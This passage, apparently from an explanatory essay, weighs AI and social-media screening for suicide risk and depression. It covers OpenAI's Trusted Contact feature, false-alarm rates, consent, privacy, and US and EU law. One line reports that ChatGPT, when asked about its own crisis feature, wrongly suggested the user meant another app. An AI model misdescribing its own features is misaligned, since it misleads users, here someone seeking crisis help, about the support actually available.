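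OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults nominate someone for the company to alert. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained staff then review the case and decide whether to send the contact a short message, with no transcript. OpenAI acknowledges that an alert may not always reflect what the person is experiencing. A false alarm could be embarrassing, but the user has accepted that risk in advance and chosen the contact.

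ChatGPT's crisis feature helps only people who have set it up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that a new user saw no mention of it when she opened an account. When she asked about it by voice, the chatbot at first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers.

Calling the police because of an automated flag would be wrong at these error rates. Officers would visit about 18 people by mistake for each person whose conversation showed the signs, and a visit can frighten or injure someone who is ill. Even a correct flag doesn't mean the person is in immediate danger. An emergency call is easier to defend when a trained person has read the conversation and found a specific plan that the user is about to carry out, and when gentler steps have failed or would take too long.

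Locking an account has a similar problem. It could cut a distressed person off from something they rely on at night, and people who hear about it will learn to hide their symptoms. A company may have good reason to refuse some requests, such as those for suicide methods, but it can do that without locking the account.

### Consent and privacy

The best argument for analysing people's text without their request is that those who most need help often don't ask for it. A Stanford HAI policy brief by one of the researchers on the Facebook study estimates that more than 30 million Americans may need mental health care and not be receiving it. The argument is stronger in a crisis, because a company whose software has found a suicide plan could hardly defend doing nothing on the grounds that the user had never opted in. Asking people to opt in will also miss many of those at greatest risk. The psychologist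 Jennifer Lockman told NPR that people who are seriously thinking about suicide believe they are a burden on others, which makes them less likely to nominate a contact.

The opposing argument is that people who make a post public have not thereby agreed to let others infer their mental health from it. Someone who posts to tell friends about a bad week has not told an employer or an insurer that they are depressed, and may not know it themselves. A model that infers depression from the post creates new, sensitive information about them, which may be wrong and which others could obtain. De Choudhury and colleagues asked for permission even though the Twitter accounts were public.

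Monitoring could also make people less honest, and Eichstaedt and colleagues warn that people may change what they write if they think someone is analysing it. This could do more harm with a chatbot, because people with more depressive symptoms disclose more to it. If they stop, they lose a source of support, and the detector has nothing to analyse. OpenAI's safety summaries make this worry more concrete, because they keep a record of a person's distress after the conversation has ended. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factuality in OpenAI's own evaluations, so some contain mistakes.

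Greater accuracy would not settle the dispute, because it would make screening more useful but also make the inference more revealing. It matters more whether the person has stated the problem and who receives the result. Someone who types that they want to die has told the chatbot, and a reply that offers help stays within that conversation. Scoring everyone's pronouns for depression and keeping the result is much harder to defend, especially with an AUC of 0.59. Asking users in advance seems the best compromise for alerts to other people. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention organisation, told NPR that people in her focus groups who had lived with suicidal thoughts wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly.

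The law treats the same inference differently depending on who makes it and where. In the United States, the main health privacy law, HIPAA, covers health care providers, insurers and companies that handle data for them. It would usually apply to a hospital that analysed its patients' posts but not to a social media or chatbot company acting on its own, though state laws may apply. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of health data whoever holds it. A company needs explicit consent or one of a few other grounds, such as protecting the life of someone who is unable to consent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that these restrictions also cover data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly.

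Some newer laws give companies a reason to look for signs of a crisis. New York requires operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and California has a similar rule for companion chatbots. How far these laws cover a general assistant depends on how they define a companion. Neither law requires companies to diagnose users, and a chatbot can refer someone to a helpline without keeping a record of their mental health.
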